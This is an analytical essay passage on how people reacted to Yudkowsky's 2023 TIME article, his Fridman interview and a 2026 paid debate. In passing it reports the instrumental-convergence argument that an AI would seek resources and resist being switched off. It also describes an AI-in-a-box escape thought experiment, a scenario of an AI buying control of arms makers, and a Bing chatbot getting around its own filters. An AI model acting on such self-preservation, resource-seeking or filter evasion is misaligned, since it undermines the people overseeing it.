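Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, then followed Yudkowsky on Twitter. One commenter took this as a sign that very rich people might begin to fund alignment research. Another linked to a February *Los Angeles Times* story about Amazon's partnership with a start-up to build a rival to ChatGPT. The follow is evidence that the article reached Bezos, or at least whoever ran his account, but it didn't commit him to anything. A businessman with money in AI had reason to follow its best-known opponent whether or not he found Yudkowsky convincing.

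LessWrong users reported a few reactions from ordinary people. One user's "very non-technical friend" had emailed them the article unprompted, because she knew they had always been a bit worried about that sort of thing, which suggests that the article was reaching people outside the tech world. Another user had met someone who did not follow the news, opposed vaccines and believed in astrology, and who responded to the word "AI" by saying that robots would eventually take over. She had apparently not read the article, so her remark is not evidence of whether it put anybody off.

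### Lilly's four friends

The same reply ended by suggesting that forum users send the article to friends and family and see what they thought. A user called lilly, who seems to have written that reply, then sent it to four friends, whom lilly described as very smart and reasonable. None of them was involved in effective altruism, worked on AI or lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and lilly had discussed AI risk with only one of them before. After talking to them, lilly wrote a summary and showed it to them before posting it.

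The first friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone. But experts, who knew much more, considered it a real possibility, so this friend favoured caution and a drastic slowdown while people put safety measures in place.

The second friend supported safeguards, thinking it obvious that something powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving was dangerous, but called the article overwrought and thought its argument had missing links. The friend asked why anyone should suppose that an AI would want our atoms, given how uncertain we must be about what it would want. They compared their first reaction to the one they had to Descartes' ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the idea of a perfect being.

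The third friend found the article hard to argue with, mainly because they knew so little compared with Yudkowsky. Disagreeing with him would have made them feel like a vaccine opponent arguing with a virologist. They thought it pretty obvious that people should slow down.

The fourth friend also deferred to Yudkowsky's knowledge but found the tone a little over the top, again because of missing links. This friend still expected AI to make the world better, but admitted they might be biased towards optimism. They agreed that there should be more safeguards, since there were almost none.

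The worry in the shortform implied that some readers like these would come away hostile, but none did. Two disliked the tone but supported safeguards. Lilly's summary does not mention airstrikes for any of the four. They may not have minded the idea, or lilly may not have asked about it, but anyone who found it monstrous would probably have said so.

Four people is still a very small sample. If a quarter of all such readers found the article repellent, four picked at random would include none of them about 32% of the time. If half did, this would happen about 6% of the time. The result therefore makes it unlikely that most readers of this type were alienated, but a large minority could have been. The sample also wasn't random. The four were friends of lilly, who had argued that the article would be well received, and a friend who has promised an opinion reads to the end and answers politely.

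Also, lilly did not ask the four friends for a p(doom) beforehand, or give the open letter to another four for comparison. The second friend already thought the combination of power, ignorance and speed was dangerous, and might have said the same after reading a calmer article or no article at all.

The friends also supported much milder measures than Yudkowsky wanted. Two favored slowing down and two favored safeguards, but none endorsed an indefinite shutdown. At least three relied on the belief that Yudkowsky, or experts in general, knew best, so their views could change quickly if they learned how many AI researchers think he is wrong. Judging by these four, he could persuade a thoughtful outsider that AI was dangerous enough to need rules without persuading them of his own case.

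Lilly called the results "anecdata" and asked others to add to them. One grateful user said they were sending the article to their own friends, mostly in rural Canada and none in tech. Wil Perkins thought nobody should share it outside the community, because it could drastically change how a newcomer saw effective altruism. Someone replied that TIME had a print readership of 1.6 million and that Yudkowsky had not used the words "effective altruism". Given that readership, the information gained from four friends was worth far more than any harm they could do.

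### Do extreme voices help moderates?

One EA Forum commenter rejected the alienation argument in general. The commenter said that every campaign has people who demand extreme measures, and that the limited evidence suggests they make the cause more visible and raise support for its moderate groups. Social scientists call this a positive radical flank effect, and a negative one when the extremists reduce support for the moderates. The commenter did not cite a study, but there are experiments that support each effect.

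*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, which the researchers kept the same, and a more radical group in the same movement, which they varied. When the radical group used tactics such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it and supported it more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

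That last result counts against the commenter's argument. Yudkowsky's agenda was extreme, but his tactic, writing for a magazine, was ordinary, and he opposed violence by private individuals. If the experiments apply to his case, the article should have done little to help researchers with milder proposals. But readers may not have separated his agenda from his tactic, since an essay that mentions bombing can feel like a threat even when its author wants only governments to do the bombing. The experiments did not test a case like that.

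*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which participants gave less support to movements whose members blocked roads, damaged property or did other things that people find harmful or disruptive. In five of the six, participants also gave less support to the cause itself. The two papers are compatible, because a radical group can make moderate groups look better while reducing sympathy for the movement as a whole. But the 2020 experiments were also about protesters' behaviour, so they are no better a match for the TIME article.

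The positive effect depends on the audience knowing of both a radical group and a moderate one. A voter who knows about Greenpeace and a milder charity can compare them. In March 2023, many TIME readers were meeting the extinction argument for the first time and knew of no moderate version that could look reasonable beside Yudkowsky's. They may have taken his views as typical of people worried about AI. Officials and journalists who already knew several people in the field could more easily make the comparison, so any flank effect was probably stronger among them.

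A LessWrong commenter described a related process, in which Ezra Klein was listening to Yudkowsky and turning his position into something more palatable. The commenter thought it was useful for one person to state the extreme view honestly while others translated it. That is plausible, but the commenter did not show that Klein got his views from Yudkowsky. Others hoped the article would widen the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming absurd. One pictured Yudkowsky "heaving a gigantic rock" through it, had no idea whether the result would be good, and felt mildly annoyed on behalf of other alignment teams whose work might now get harder.

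Two LessWrong commenters questioned whether the article needed to mention airstrikes. One had woken to find the AI researcher Timnit Gebru sharing a post about the article on LinkedIn, with hundreds of reactions. They noticed how much attention went to the sentence about airstrikes, and advised keeping the call for action strong but vague so that nobody could quote it out of context. The other thought at first that "make it illegal" would have been enough, but became less sure because politicians seem to win support for new laws by talking about long prison sentences.

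Yudkowsky's explanation on Twitter was that a writer who asks for a law should admit that the law would be backed by force. This is a respectable principle, and his defenders on the EA Forum praised his frankness. But the principle did not require him to discuss nuclear war in the same short article. Critics got their most quotable material from a few dozen words, and he could have left out most of them and still called for an enforced treaty.

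### Could one man still discredit everyone?

An EA Forum commenter doubted that Yudkowsky could harm the credibility of AI risk. So many people were worried about extinction from AI, or soon would be, that their credibility would vary widely, and a reader who dismissed Yudkowsky might still listen to somebody else. The commenter accepted that this had been less true when the subject got only a handful of major news articles. But by the spring of 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Gary Marcus, Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari were all talking about the risks. The commenter thought it was neither possible nor desirable to impose a common message on so many people.

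This is probably the best answer to the fear that Yudkowsky would discredit the whole cause. People who made their reputations in other fields keep them when they speak about AI risk, and Hinton's did not depend on an article in TIME. The argument is weaker for a young alignment researcher, or an employee of a charity that readers associate with Yudkowsky, who has no famous career to point to when an official asks whether they are one of the people who want to bomb data centres. Having many speakers also protects only those whom the audience can tell apart. The commenter admitted that outsiders might still lump everyone together, but thought this was becoming less likely. A reporter at the White House asked about Yudkowsky's prediction a day after publication, so at that point he was at least one of the most widely heard speakers.

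On LessWrong, a user who shared much of Yudkowsky's alarm expected the article to do more harm than good. They called him "obnoxious, arrogant, and most importantly, disliked", though they also thought him a much better thinker than most people and badly underrated. They expected the public to take extinction risk less seriously the more it associated the idea with him. When somebody asked, "Who else is gonna write the article?", the user conceded that nobody was saying such things loudly in a major outlet. They had said something similar, but only on LessWrong.

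One LessWrong commenter dismissed the article as a contribution to TIME's Ideas section, saying it had less vetting than a popular newsletter. Another noted that TIME had credited an artist for an illustration of a mushroom cloud made of circuits and had listed the article among its editor's picks. A third, who had been in touch with a TIME staff writer, reported that the magazine had approached Yudkowsky and asked him to write something. If so, he did not displace a calmer author who had been pitching TIME a piece. If he had refused, the magazine might have asked someone else or published nothing beyond its news story on the open letter.

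### A reader who lost trust in him

In May 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Critch asked LessWrong readers to be less hostile towards AI experts. In the comments, a user called Noosphere said their worries about Yudkowsky began with the TIME article. They came away convinced that he was overconfident and could not talk about AI risk without polarizing people. They also thought his statements were misleading at best, and that the public could not check them.

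Noosphere first wrote that the article contained "calls for nuclear strikes on AI centers". Another user told them to stop lying. Noosphere reread the article, admitted to having misremembered it and changed the charge to airstrikes and acts of war, but still thought Yudkowsky came dangerously close to hoping for warfare. A third user thought the correction was a deflection, and asked why it mattered which side launched first if a raid on a country that had never signed the agreement provoked a nuclear response.

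The false memory weakens Noosphere's account of what had gone wrong, but the loss of trust was real, and rereading the article did not undo it. Within two months, Noosphere, a regular LessWrong reader, had come to remember "some risk of nuclear exchange" as a plan for nuclear strikes. A TIME reader who misremembered the article in the same way would have been much less likely to check it, or to know anyone who would object.

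One comment like this cannot show how common the reaction was. The person Noosphere was answering had also stopped admiring Yudkowsky, but because of a Facebook post from almost seven years earlier, in which he had mused about a virus that would alter the genes of his political opponents. Some readers who trace their doubts to the article may have developed them anyway. Other users came to the opposite view after a closer look. In the LessWrong thread on the article, one commenter had called it harmful, primarily because of "the call for violence", but retracted the comment after replies persuaded them that Yudkowsky had not advocated violence.

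Noosphere had lost confidence in Yudkowsky but still cared about AI risk. They were glad that the subject was still mostly outside party politics, and wanted it to stay there. They worried about his effect on other people's opinion of AI risk, but gave no example of anyone whose opinion had changed.

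## The Fridman interview and the argument over preparation and dress

Lex Fridman released his interview with Yudkowsky the day after the TIME article. One LessWrong reader predicted that the interview would bring the site more new users than Bankless or TIME had, because of the size and make-up of Fridman's audience. The LessWrong thread on the interview was fairly calm. A harsher argument broke out in April under a post about publicity in general, and soon turned to whether Yudkowsky had prepared and to his headwear. LessWrong users were still arguing about his clothes in 2026.

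### What LessWrong readers thought was missing

One reader called the interview a wild conversation and was glad that Fridman had given Yudkowsky so much time, but felt that Fridman kept changing the subject as Yudkowsky built towards a crucial point. Another said that anyone who knew Fridman's earlier interviews could have predicted this, and advised Yudkowsky to answer each digression quickly and return to his argument before Fridman could ask a follow-up.

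The most useful complaint was that Yudkowsky had not properly explained an argument that alignment researchers call "convergent instrumental goals". Whatever an AI is trying to do, it will usually do it better with more computers, money and energy, and it can't do it at all if someone switches it off. Most goals, however harmless they sound, therefore give it a reason to gather resources and protect itself, which puts it in conflict with people by default. The commenter thought that listeners who hadn't heard this would assume an AI becomes dangerous only after some strange leap, which engineers could surely prevent. Someone else agreed that Yudkowsky had assumed too much prior knowledge, but thought the emotional side of his delivery was already very good.

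Readers also thought Yudkowsky had stayed too long on one thought experiment. He asked Fridman what he would do if he were a very fast mind in a box, in a world of much slower and stupider aliens, to make a large gap in intelligence easier to picture. Fridman struggled to answer, and Yudkowsky kept leading him back to the question. One commenter found the exchange "pretty painful" and suggested that Yudkowsky should have offered Fridman several answers to choose from. Another said that when they get frustrated with people for not understanding, they are often just boring them.

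Some regulars thought one of his arguments was weak in itself. About an hour and 25 minutes in, Yudkowsky argued that a weaker AI would not be much help in solving alignment, because its developers would have trained it to give answers that people approve of, which may not be true. A commenter objected that people can check some answers. If you ask for the cube root of 148,877, you will approve only of 53. Someone else thought Yudkowsky contradicted himself by doubting that humans could check an AI's solution, since he believes that humans could solve alignment and that checking a solution is easier than finding one. A defender replied that human researchers don't have to worry about their colleagues deceiving them. That removes much of the contradiction, but listeners would have had to work it out for themselves.

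Two people in the thread said they were new to the site. The first, a Fridman listener who had read only a little of Yudkowsky's work, liked the box as a way to picture superior intelligence but thought it relied on an unstated assumption that an AI would be alien to us. Because developers train these systems on human writing, this newcomer preferred to imagine a fast human in a box in a world of slower humans, and thought the fast human would probably not want to kill all the others. The newcomer compared training to finding the highest point of a mathematical function, where different methods tend to reach the same answer. A regular pointed out that such methods find a local peak that depends on where they start, so training could produce very different minds that perform equally well. The second newcomer asked why a machine that doesn't age would be impatient with slow people.

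Both newcomers understood the thought experiment well enough to question its assumptions, and neither treated Yudkowsky as a crank. The first was unconvinced on a central point but interested enough to write a long comment about it. The two are a tiny, self-selected part of the audience. Both gained interest in the subject, but it's not clear that either raised their p(doom).

Participants also discussed Yudkowsky's sincerity. One, who disagreed with him on a lot, thought his pessimism had to be selfless, because if he is right nobody will be left to give him credit. Another replied that nobody could prove him wrong in his lifetime and that his position had brought him influence that mainstream views would not have, but still believed he was sincere. A third, who already respected him, took seriously his story about a Bing chatbot that got around its own filters to urge a parent not to give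 up on a poisoned child. This listener would normally have dismissed the story, but didn't because Yudkowsky had told it.

### "Catching the Eye of Sauron"

In April, after the Patel interview, a LessWrong user published a post called "Catching the Eye of Sauron". The title compares mass public attention to the eye with which Sauron searches for his enemies in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. Yudkowsky was now seeking that attention, and even spent hours answering strangers on Twitter. The author argued that Yudkowsky was engaged in "memetic warfare", a contest over which ideas spread, whether he liked it or not.

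The author thought MIRI could sensibly either avoid mass attention entirely or seek it with a proper strategy. Instead, in the author's view, it was drifting between the two and ignoring easy improvements. The author did not put all the blame on Yudkowsky, saying he had already done more than anyone could expect of one person, and asked why other responsible people had not stepped in. The author also feared that the little work outsiders could see might be all that was being done.

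Yudkowsky had told Patel that he had tried very hard to find people who could replace him, but the author also thought he was looking in the wrong way. The author doubted that long essays would reach such people, and guessed that fewer than 100 people with nearly enough ability had read the Sequences. With ten or a thousand times as many informed supporters, the author argued, the idea would stop sounding crazy. As things stood, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared arguing with Yudkowsky's camp to debating creationists, but was willing to talk to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also warns about AI. This suggests that the messenger mattered to at least one expert. But Russell was a well-known professor long before 2023, so LeCun may have been responding to academic rank rather than to anything Yudkowsky did on a podcast.

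On 24 July 2023 the author added a note saying that they no longer endorsed certain sections, but that the central dilemma remained and MIRI still had to choose. The author did not identify the sections, so it would be unfair to hold them to any particular suggestion.

The post never shows why the middle course should be worse than silence. A few imperfect interviews might still do more good than none. The author assumed that clumsy publicity does lasting harm, which is what the two camps disagreed about.

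The post listed a Twitter exchange with Elon Musk among the missed opportunities, because its author thought Yudkowsky had refused to engage with him. Several commenters disagreed. One said Yudkowsky had engaged, by truthfully telling Musk that it would be very hard to spend a lot of money usefully on the problem. The same commenter recalled that an earlier attempt to interest Musk in AI safety had ended with him helping to found OpenAI, which the commenter thought had made the danger worse. The disagreement was about policy, because Musk's interest would have been good publicity but Yudkowsky's allies had reason to fear what he would do next.

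Another commenter was surprised that the post had so many upvotes, since it seemed to blame the person who had done most to warn humanity. One commenter eagerly offered to help, saying their background was extremely relevant, and a former volunteer confirmed that this person had a long history of attracting large numbers on social media. Someone else asked whether Yudkowsky had a PR team and assumed that he did not.

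### A rating of 4 out of 10

One commenter called the Fridman interview a horrible performance and the easiest example of poor publicity. They said Yudkowsky had spoken to millions of educated viewers without notes, quotations or an outline. They thought someone who had never heard of him would have found him arrogant, anxious and out of touch.

They rated the interview at about 4 out of 10, compared with what Yudkowsky could have done after 80 hours of preparation with help from friends and colleagues. They said he should have prepared a list of convincing arguments, stories and analogies, and statements from respected AI researchers admitting that nobody has a solution for superintelligence. They added that he could have paid someone who knew his arguments to write notes for him.

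This rating reflects one regular reader's disappointment. The commenter imagined how a newcomer would react but did not cite any newcomer who had reacted that way. They also asked how many hours Yudkowsky had prepared and got no answer, so the claim that he had not prepared was an inference from how the interview sounded.

A lack of preparation plausibly explains some of the faults. Notes could have reminded Yudkowsky to explain why most goals lead an AI to seek resources, and a quotation from a famous researcher might have reassured viewers that he was not alone. But it doesn't explain why the thought experiment failed. According to the first newcomer in the interview thread, Yudkowsky said he had been working on that analogy for a while. Practice with people who did not already know where it led may have helped him more than notes.

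The commenter estimated that the audience had given Yudkowsky about six million hours of attention. That is roughly 1.8 million views multiplied by the interview's full length, which assumes everyone watched to the end. If the average viewer watched for half an hour, the total would be 900,000 hours. That is still a lot, but most viewers would have heard only the early part, which makes it more important to explain the basic argument near the start.

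The same commenter expected that Robert Miles (who makes videos about AI safety), Connor Leahy (who ran an AI safety company) and the interviewer Michaël Trazzi would each score at least 8 out of 10 if interviewed. The commenter wanted Yudkowsky to use whatever goodwill he had with Fridman to get one of them invited. Another user praised a talk by Leahy, who "looks like a tech wizard", and proposed sending a "council of charming doomers" to the media.

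### Reddit comments and a hostile tweet

A defender of the interview looked at the top comments about it on r/lexfridman, a Reddit forum for fans of the show, and found them mostly positive. They seemed more positive than the comments on Fridman's recent interview with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The defender quoted several comments from each discussion.

One listener found Yudkowsky's interview dark. The difference between human time and AI time "really got" this listener, since a computer runs day and night, far faster than a brain. Another was glad to hear an extreme voice as a counterweight to so much optimism about AI. Altman's listeners complained about his voice and said he dodged technical questions.

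These comments are among the few recorded reactions from people outside LessWrong. The remark about time describes the difference in speed that the box experiment was meant to convey. LessWrong regulars had found that exchange awkward to watch. The listener may have been thinking of another part of the interview, but evidently understood some of what Yudkowsky was trying to explain.

The comments are weaker evidence that the interview was well received in general. A third quoted commenter was surprised to see "so many skeptical comments" about Yudkowsky, so many others in the same discussion were critical. This commenter already considered him brilliant, had a favourite among his earlier podcasts, and was "really excited" for this one, which suggests that they praised him before listening to the interview.

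The comparison with Altman does not help much either. As the critic replied, Altman had to be coy about his company's plans, and one of the supposedly negative comments made fun of Fridman and took Altman's side. Altman also did not have to persuade anyone that they were going to die. The defender conceded that the sampling method was not great but later called the comments a relatively random sample, even though they were the ones Reddit users had voted to the top.

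In reply, the critic cited a hostile tweet that had 50,000 views and said it probably mattered more than all the Reddit comments combined. The defender replied that 50,000 views was not many for a tweet. They remembered seeing tweets about the interview that had more than 100,000 views, and thought these were positive but weren't sure.

The tweet's 50,000 views measure how often Twitter displayed it, not how many people agreed with it. Even if each view came from a different person, that is under 3% of the interview's 1.8 million views. The tweet shows only that one person disliked Yudkowsky and that others could see it. The tweets the defender half-remembered are even weaker evidence, because nobody could look them up. But the defender's more modest claim, that Yudkowsky seems odd but obviously means what he says, fits the comments on both forums fairly well.

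### A wife, a friend, a brother and irritated outsiders

One commenter accepted the post's criticism but thought the publicity was working anyway. A friend who had never read LessWrong was now blogging about why we are going to die. The commenter's wife, who did not work in tech and had never been particularly interested in AI, was seeing TikTok videos in which people said the same. The commenter considered the effect positive overall, but said it was early to tell and expected things to go wrong soon.

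The friend's case is stronger evidence, because writing a blog post takes some conviction. But the commenter didn't say whether the friend had listened to Yudkowsky or had become worried after using GPT-4. The videos TikTok chose for the wife show only that the extinction argument had spread well beyond its usual audience, and she may have found them ridiculous. Both changes came during weeks of news about AI.

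Another commenter, by contrast, said that everyone they had heard from outside the rationalist community had reacted badly or with irritation at "the whole topic and the whole community". The commenter thought the podcasts were doing much more harm than good, and that Yudkowsky should improve quickly or step aside as the public face of alignment. They said this with regret, because they loved him and valued his work. They could not see where he would find the energy to improve, given how desperate he felt.

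This is the most direct report of damage in the thread, because the irritation extended to other people who warn about AI. But the commenter didn't say how many outsiders there were, what they had watched, or whether they were interested before. The commenter had published a post the day before arguing that this style of persuasion polarizes people, and so may have been more alert to bad reactions. The optimist may likewise have paid more attention to the friend's blog than to friends who rolled their eyes, and both accounts can be true.

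A commenter in another LessWrong discussion wrote that a brother they greatly respected had decided the risk from advanced AI wasn't worth his attention because Yudkowsky and his circle seemed "culty". One of his two main reasons was Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. The other was Yudkowsky's secrecy about a series of games in which he played an AI and tried to talk another person into releasing it. Yudkowsky's reputation had clearly put off one intelligent listener, but both stories dated from 2010 or earlier. More preparation for the Fridman interview would not have removed them, though a bigger audience gave more people a reason to look them up.

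A commenter on "Catching the Eye of Sauron" proposed building a database of attempts to convince different kinds of people, to work out which arguments did best with each group. If people had reported their failures as carefully as their successes, this could have provided better evidence than arguing over stories about wives and brothers.

### The fedora

The post's list of easy improvements also led to an argument about Yudkowsky's fedora. Online, the hat had become a joke about awkward men who think they are cleverer than everyone else, and some people associated it with resentment of women. Critics thought he shouldn't wear it when he spoke to the public.

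One user strongly disagreed, saying that telling people to be less than themselves gave off a "vibe of fakeness" and comparing it to a mother who won't let you go out dressed like that. They thought critics were worrying about the tastes of a few people online rather than those of the average American, officials or AI researchers. They thought Yudkowsky probably knew about the stereotype and might be reclaiming the hat or showing that he did not care about mockery. They also doubted that conventional publicity would work, since the Kardashians and the YouTube star MrBeast had succeeded by doing something new.

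The critic replied that making the fedora respectable again was a worthwhile aim, but preventing human extinction was more important, so Yudkowsky should drop the hat if that helped even slightly. The hat's defender said they would object to a Soviet flag or a provocative political slogan, but thought the critic was exaggerating how many people minded a fedora. The critic agreed that this was probably a "Very Online" concern and that most people wouldn't notice, but still thought that anyone used to the media would choose their clothes carefully before an interview.

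The person who had defended the hat later said, "I was wrong." Yudkowsky had explained on Twitter that he wore the fedora because he liked how it looked. According to this person, Yudkowsky also said that he did not try to represent his followers and their interests, because that way of thinking fails, and that he was open to suggestions for another hat.

His answer ruled out the theory that the hat was a clever strategy. It also showed that he did not see himself as the spokesman his critics wanted. The hat could still have done harm, because audiences form an impression of a cause from whoever talks about it, whatever he thinks his role is. But nobody in the exchange mentioned a viewer who had been put off by the hat, and people who listened to the interview through a podcast app could not see it.

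### The request for one complete written case

A commenter on the same post made a more substantial request, for a full written version of Yudkowsky's argument. The commenter said that many people heard the podcasts, became concerned but not convinced, and then asked for something solid to read. The commenter wanted a text that a newcomer could finish in a few hours, with every term explained, every step spelled out and every claim referenced. Yudkowsky would also have to accept it as a fair version for critics to attack.

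Readers suggested many substitutes. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, offered a paper he had written with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann as the closest thing that might pass peer review in machine learning. Others recommended Robert Miles's videos or a section of a very long blog post. Someone familiar with the literature said that people had been trying to write such a text for years and that it was hard. Yudkowsky had written much of it on Arbital, an earlier website for explanations, but too technically for this purpose. One commenter insisted that no logically consistent version existed anywhere. Another replied, "Here is someone we have failed", convinced that good explanations existed and that this person hadn't found them.

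An exchange about Ngo's paper shows why AI risk was difficult to explain, since readers objected both when details were missing and when they were supplied. One reader thought the paper well written but said it became vague at the critical step, where an AI gets into factories that make weapons. Someone replied that you cannot predict in detail what something cleverer than you will do, but gave an example in which the AI makes a fortune on the stock market, buys shares in arms manufacturers and has them install its software. Someone then objected that financial firms check their customers' identities, so no machine could anonymously move that much money without deceiving dozens of careful people.

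Even so, the request was a good one. A podcast guest who can't answer everyone's objections can still tell listeners where to find the answers, but this evidence suggests Yudkowsky had no single place to send them. Two years after these interviews, he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gave the general public one place to start.

### The paid debate of May 2026

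The argument over clothes returned after a much stranger appearance. In the spring of 2026 an anonymous Twitter user called 47F, who claimed to direct an AI laboratory, offered Yudkowsky $10,000 to debate him. Liron Shapira, whose show Doom Debates is about AI extinction, agreed to host the debate on his personal YouTube channel. Shapira said in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* (2026) that the money was already in escrow and that Yudkowsky would receive it just for turning up. He denied that this was a cash grab. In his interpretation, Yudkowsky wanted strangers to have a way to prove they were serious about debating him, and thought $10,000 was a suitable threshold.

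47F seemed able to afford the fee without being serious. Shapira said 47F had been talking trash on Twitter for weeks and had predicted that Shapira would refuse to release the recording. 47F had also given Shapira's show $100 with the message "Cause I dumb". One Twitter user said he would want ten times the fee to debate someone like him.

They recorded the debate on 4 May. Within about a week, a LessWrong user published *Please Be Serious*, which asked Yudkowsky to stop making public appearances altogether. According to the post, 47F had interrupted, yelled and sworn, and Yudkowsky had perhaps seemed sane by comparison. But the author thought 47F was right that agreeing to the debate might have been a mistake. Well-known people are careful about whom they appear with, because a farce can damage a reputation that has become valuable.

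Yudkowsky had also worn a steampunk outfit, a Victorian science-fiction costume with goggles and a hat. *Please Be Serious* argued that a charming speaker with impeccable credentials might get away with this, but that each of Yudkowsky's appearances hurt the cause because he had not finished high school and was not very charismatic. It recommended that he keep writing and leave the speaking to someone like Soares.

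The post quoted Yudkowsky as saying that "if it ever starts looking like the difference between death and life" he might change his ways, or more likely withdraw from public view. The author took this to mean he thinks humanity is doomed and so sees no reason to protect his reputation. Yudkowsky does not say that in the quotation. He seems to mean that he would act if he thought the matter important enough, which suggests that he did not believe his critics about its effects.

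A commenter who claimed to be no fan of Yudkowsky defended him by comparing him with Richard Stallman, the eccentric founder of the free software movement. The commenter said that respectable intellectuals had spoken for that movement at the same time as Stallman, and that they could win over people who trust a business suit while he attracted outliers. The outliers Yudkowsky attracted, the commenter added, had been unusually good at spreading his ideas. The author replied that most people still understood little about AI safety, so it made more sense to appeal to them than to steampunk enthusiasts.

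The comparison with Stallman depends on more respectable people also making the argument. By 2026 many were, and the commenter noted that even billionaires were talking about extinction. The comparison would have been a weaker defence of the fedora in March 2023, when a Fridman viewer might never have heard anyone else make the argument. The commenter also did not show that Stallman had helped the free software movement more than he embarrassed it.

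Other people objected to the request itself. One found it authoritarian to tell people how to dress. Another compared it to asking a gay person to hide their sexuality for the sake of public approval. The author rejected the comparison because clothes are much easier to change and Yudkowsky had worn ordinary ones before. The second objector admitted that ordinary clothes would improve Yudkowsky's reputation a little, and would have wanted them for a meeting with the president. But they did not think a tired man in his forties who expects the world to end should have to give up a fun hat for an unimportant debate. The author and this objector agreed that ordinary clothes would help, but disagreed about how much they would help and how much anyone may ask of Yudkowsky.

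The effect was probably small, since the debate had only 17,000 YouTube views when the objector checked, under 1% of the Fridman interview's total. The author answered that opponents could use the video later as proof that Yudkowsky was an unqualified grifter, but that risk applies to any recorded appearance.

Nobody had much evidence about how the outfit looked to strangers. One commenter guessed that people are tired of polished professionals and might prefer someone more casual, but admitted having no proof. The author, who came from Florida, said people they knew there would be distracted by the outfit. A commenter on a Substack article criticizing Yudkowsky's part in the debate had only listened to the audio and came away with a worse impression of 47F, who seemed to them to have prepared nicknames and puns but few facts. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that some of the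 criticism was about what people saw rather than what he said.

Yudkowsky was apparently not discouraged. Shapira (2026), in *Doom Debates!*, lists an 8 May follow-up stream with a chapter called "Yud Wants Round 2". Another chapter quotes a YouTube reaction, "Five Minutes In, Already Unhinged", without making clear which debater the viewer meant.

### The r/samharris poll

*Please Be Serious* did cite one set of numbers. Members of r/samharris, a Reddit forum about the podcaster Sam Harris, had voted on whether people should take Yudkowsky seriously, and 300 of 571 said no. *Please Be Serious* called this vote the best available evidence of whether he persuades a general audience.

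A defender who hadn't seen the poll before took it as good news. Yudkowsky argues for a surprising and alarming conclusion, so it seemed "a good achievement" that 45% took him seriously. People would be hard to convince whoever was speaking, and the fact that many remained unconvinced did not mean he was doing a bad job. (The 271 people who did not answer no make up 47%, so the defender was either rounding or leaving out voters who had chosen a third answer.)

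The author replied that the question was about taking Yudkowsky seriously, not agreeing with him. They took the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig fairly seriously, for example, while rejecting his arguments for God. This is a fair reading of the question, and it makes 300 noes worse for Yudkowsky than the defender allowed. But voters may not have made this distinction. Someone who thinks the extinction argument is nonsense can easily say that nobody should take its best-known advocate seriously, without having any opinion of how he speaks or dresses.

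The poll cannot show what effect the outfit had, because the author cited it as evidence that people were sceptical even before much of the media scrutiny. It also gives no earlier figure for the same people, so it can't show whether any interview changed how sceptical they were. Members of r/samharris are not a general audience, since Yudkowsky had been on Harris's podcast in 2018 and many of them would already have had an opinion of him. Even if the voters had been a random sample of the forum, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, too large to establish that most members rejected him.

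The forum did not vote on another speaker for comparison. A result of about 45% for Soares would have suggested that members were reacting to the conclusion he and Yudkowsky share, while 65% would have pointed to Yudkowsky's manner or history. The author did suggest a new poll, on Yudkowsky's charisma, and asked the defender to bet on the result. The defender was willing to bet that Yudkowsky would rank in the top tenth of the population as a public speaker, but didn't care to run the poll.

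## The TED talk and the claim that he was creating polarization

Most complaints about Yudkowsky's hat or lack of notes assumed that a poor performance only wasted an opportunity. Some critics thought it did more harm by turning listeners into opponents. In their view, someone with no firm opinion on AI risk might take offence at him and start looking for reasons why he must be wrong. LessWrong users called this polarization, meaning that people were hardening into two camps over the danger of AI, regardless of political party. If they were right, a better speaker could not easily repair the damage later, because some of the audience would have stopped listening.

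### How disrespect could make opponents

Seth Herd, who had done academic research on cognitive biases, set out the theory in a LessWrong post in April 2023. He thought opinion was moving the right way. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had alarmed people with its aggressive behaviour, and some well-known sceptics had begun to take the danger more seriously. He expected more such scares, but feared that people who worried about AI would waste them by presenting detailed arguments too forcefully.

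In his account, a speaker has thought about the subject a thousand times as much as the audience and lets it show. Listeners sense a lack of respect, often without identifying its source, and start wanting the speaker to be wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and remember whatever supports the view one prefers, then makes objections come easily to mind. Thinking about the other side's evidence feels unpleasant, so they avoid it. Their friends and colleagues reward them for sharing the group's important beliefs. Someone who began with mild doubts ends up defending a position alongside allies who hold it too.

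Overstated certainty can start the same process. Herd wrote that Yudkowsky might reasonably say doom is 99% likely given certain assumptions, but that a busy listener won't wait for the assumptions and will decide he is crazy.

Herd worried most about experts. He was repeatedly surprised by how easily he could convince laypeople that AI was dangerous and how hard it was to convince people in machine learning, whose opinions the public follows. He described a close friend who had worked at DeepMind. Their first real conversation about the risk went almost as badly as Herd had feared. In the next, he stayed calm and listened, and they found that they mainly disagreed about timing. The friend thought the dangerous kind of AI was about thirty years away, if it ever came. Herd doesn't say that his friend changed his mind.

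EconTalk was a better example for his theory. Russ Roberts had interviewed the writer Erik Hoel, who explained extinction risk in what Herd called a sensible, gentle way, and Roberts seemed "pretty much won over" after earlier scepticism. Yudkowsky appeared on the show the following month, in the interview that a listener on The Motte called a train wreck. The two guests gave similar warnings on the same show and got very different reviews. But the reviews came from different people, and Hoel's success was in persuading the host, whereas Yudkowsky's supposed failure was with the audience.

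### Climate change and the backfire effect

Herd based his warning on the climate debate. He wrote that half of the public became substantially more sceptical of human-caused climate change as the evidence and expert opinion converged. He doubted that this was caused by the "backfire effect", in which people who see evidence against a belief end up holding it more strongly. The effect seemed to occur only in some situations, which he took as good news because it meant that arguments could still work.

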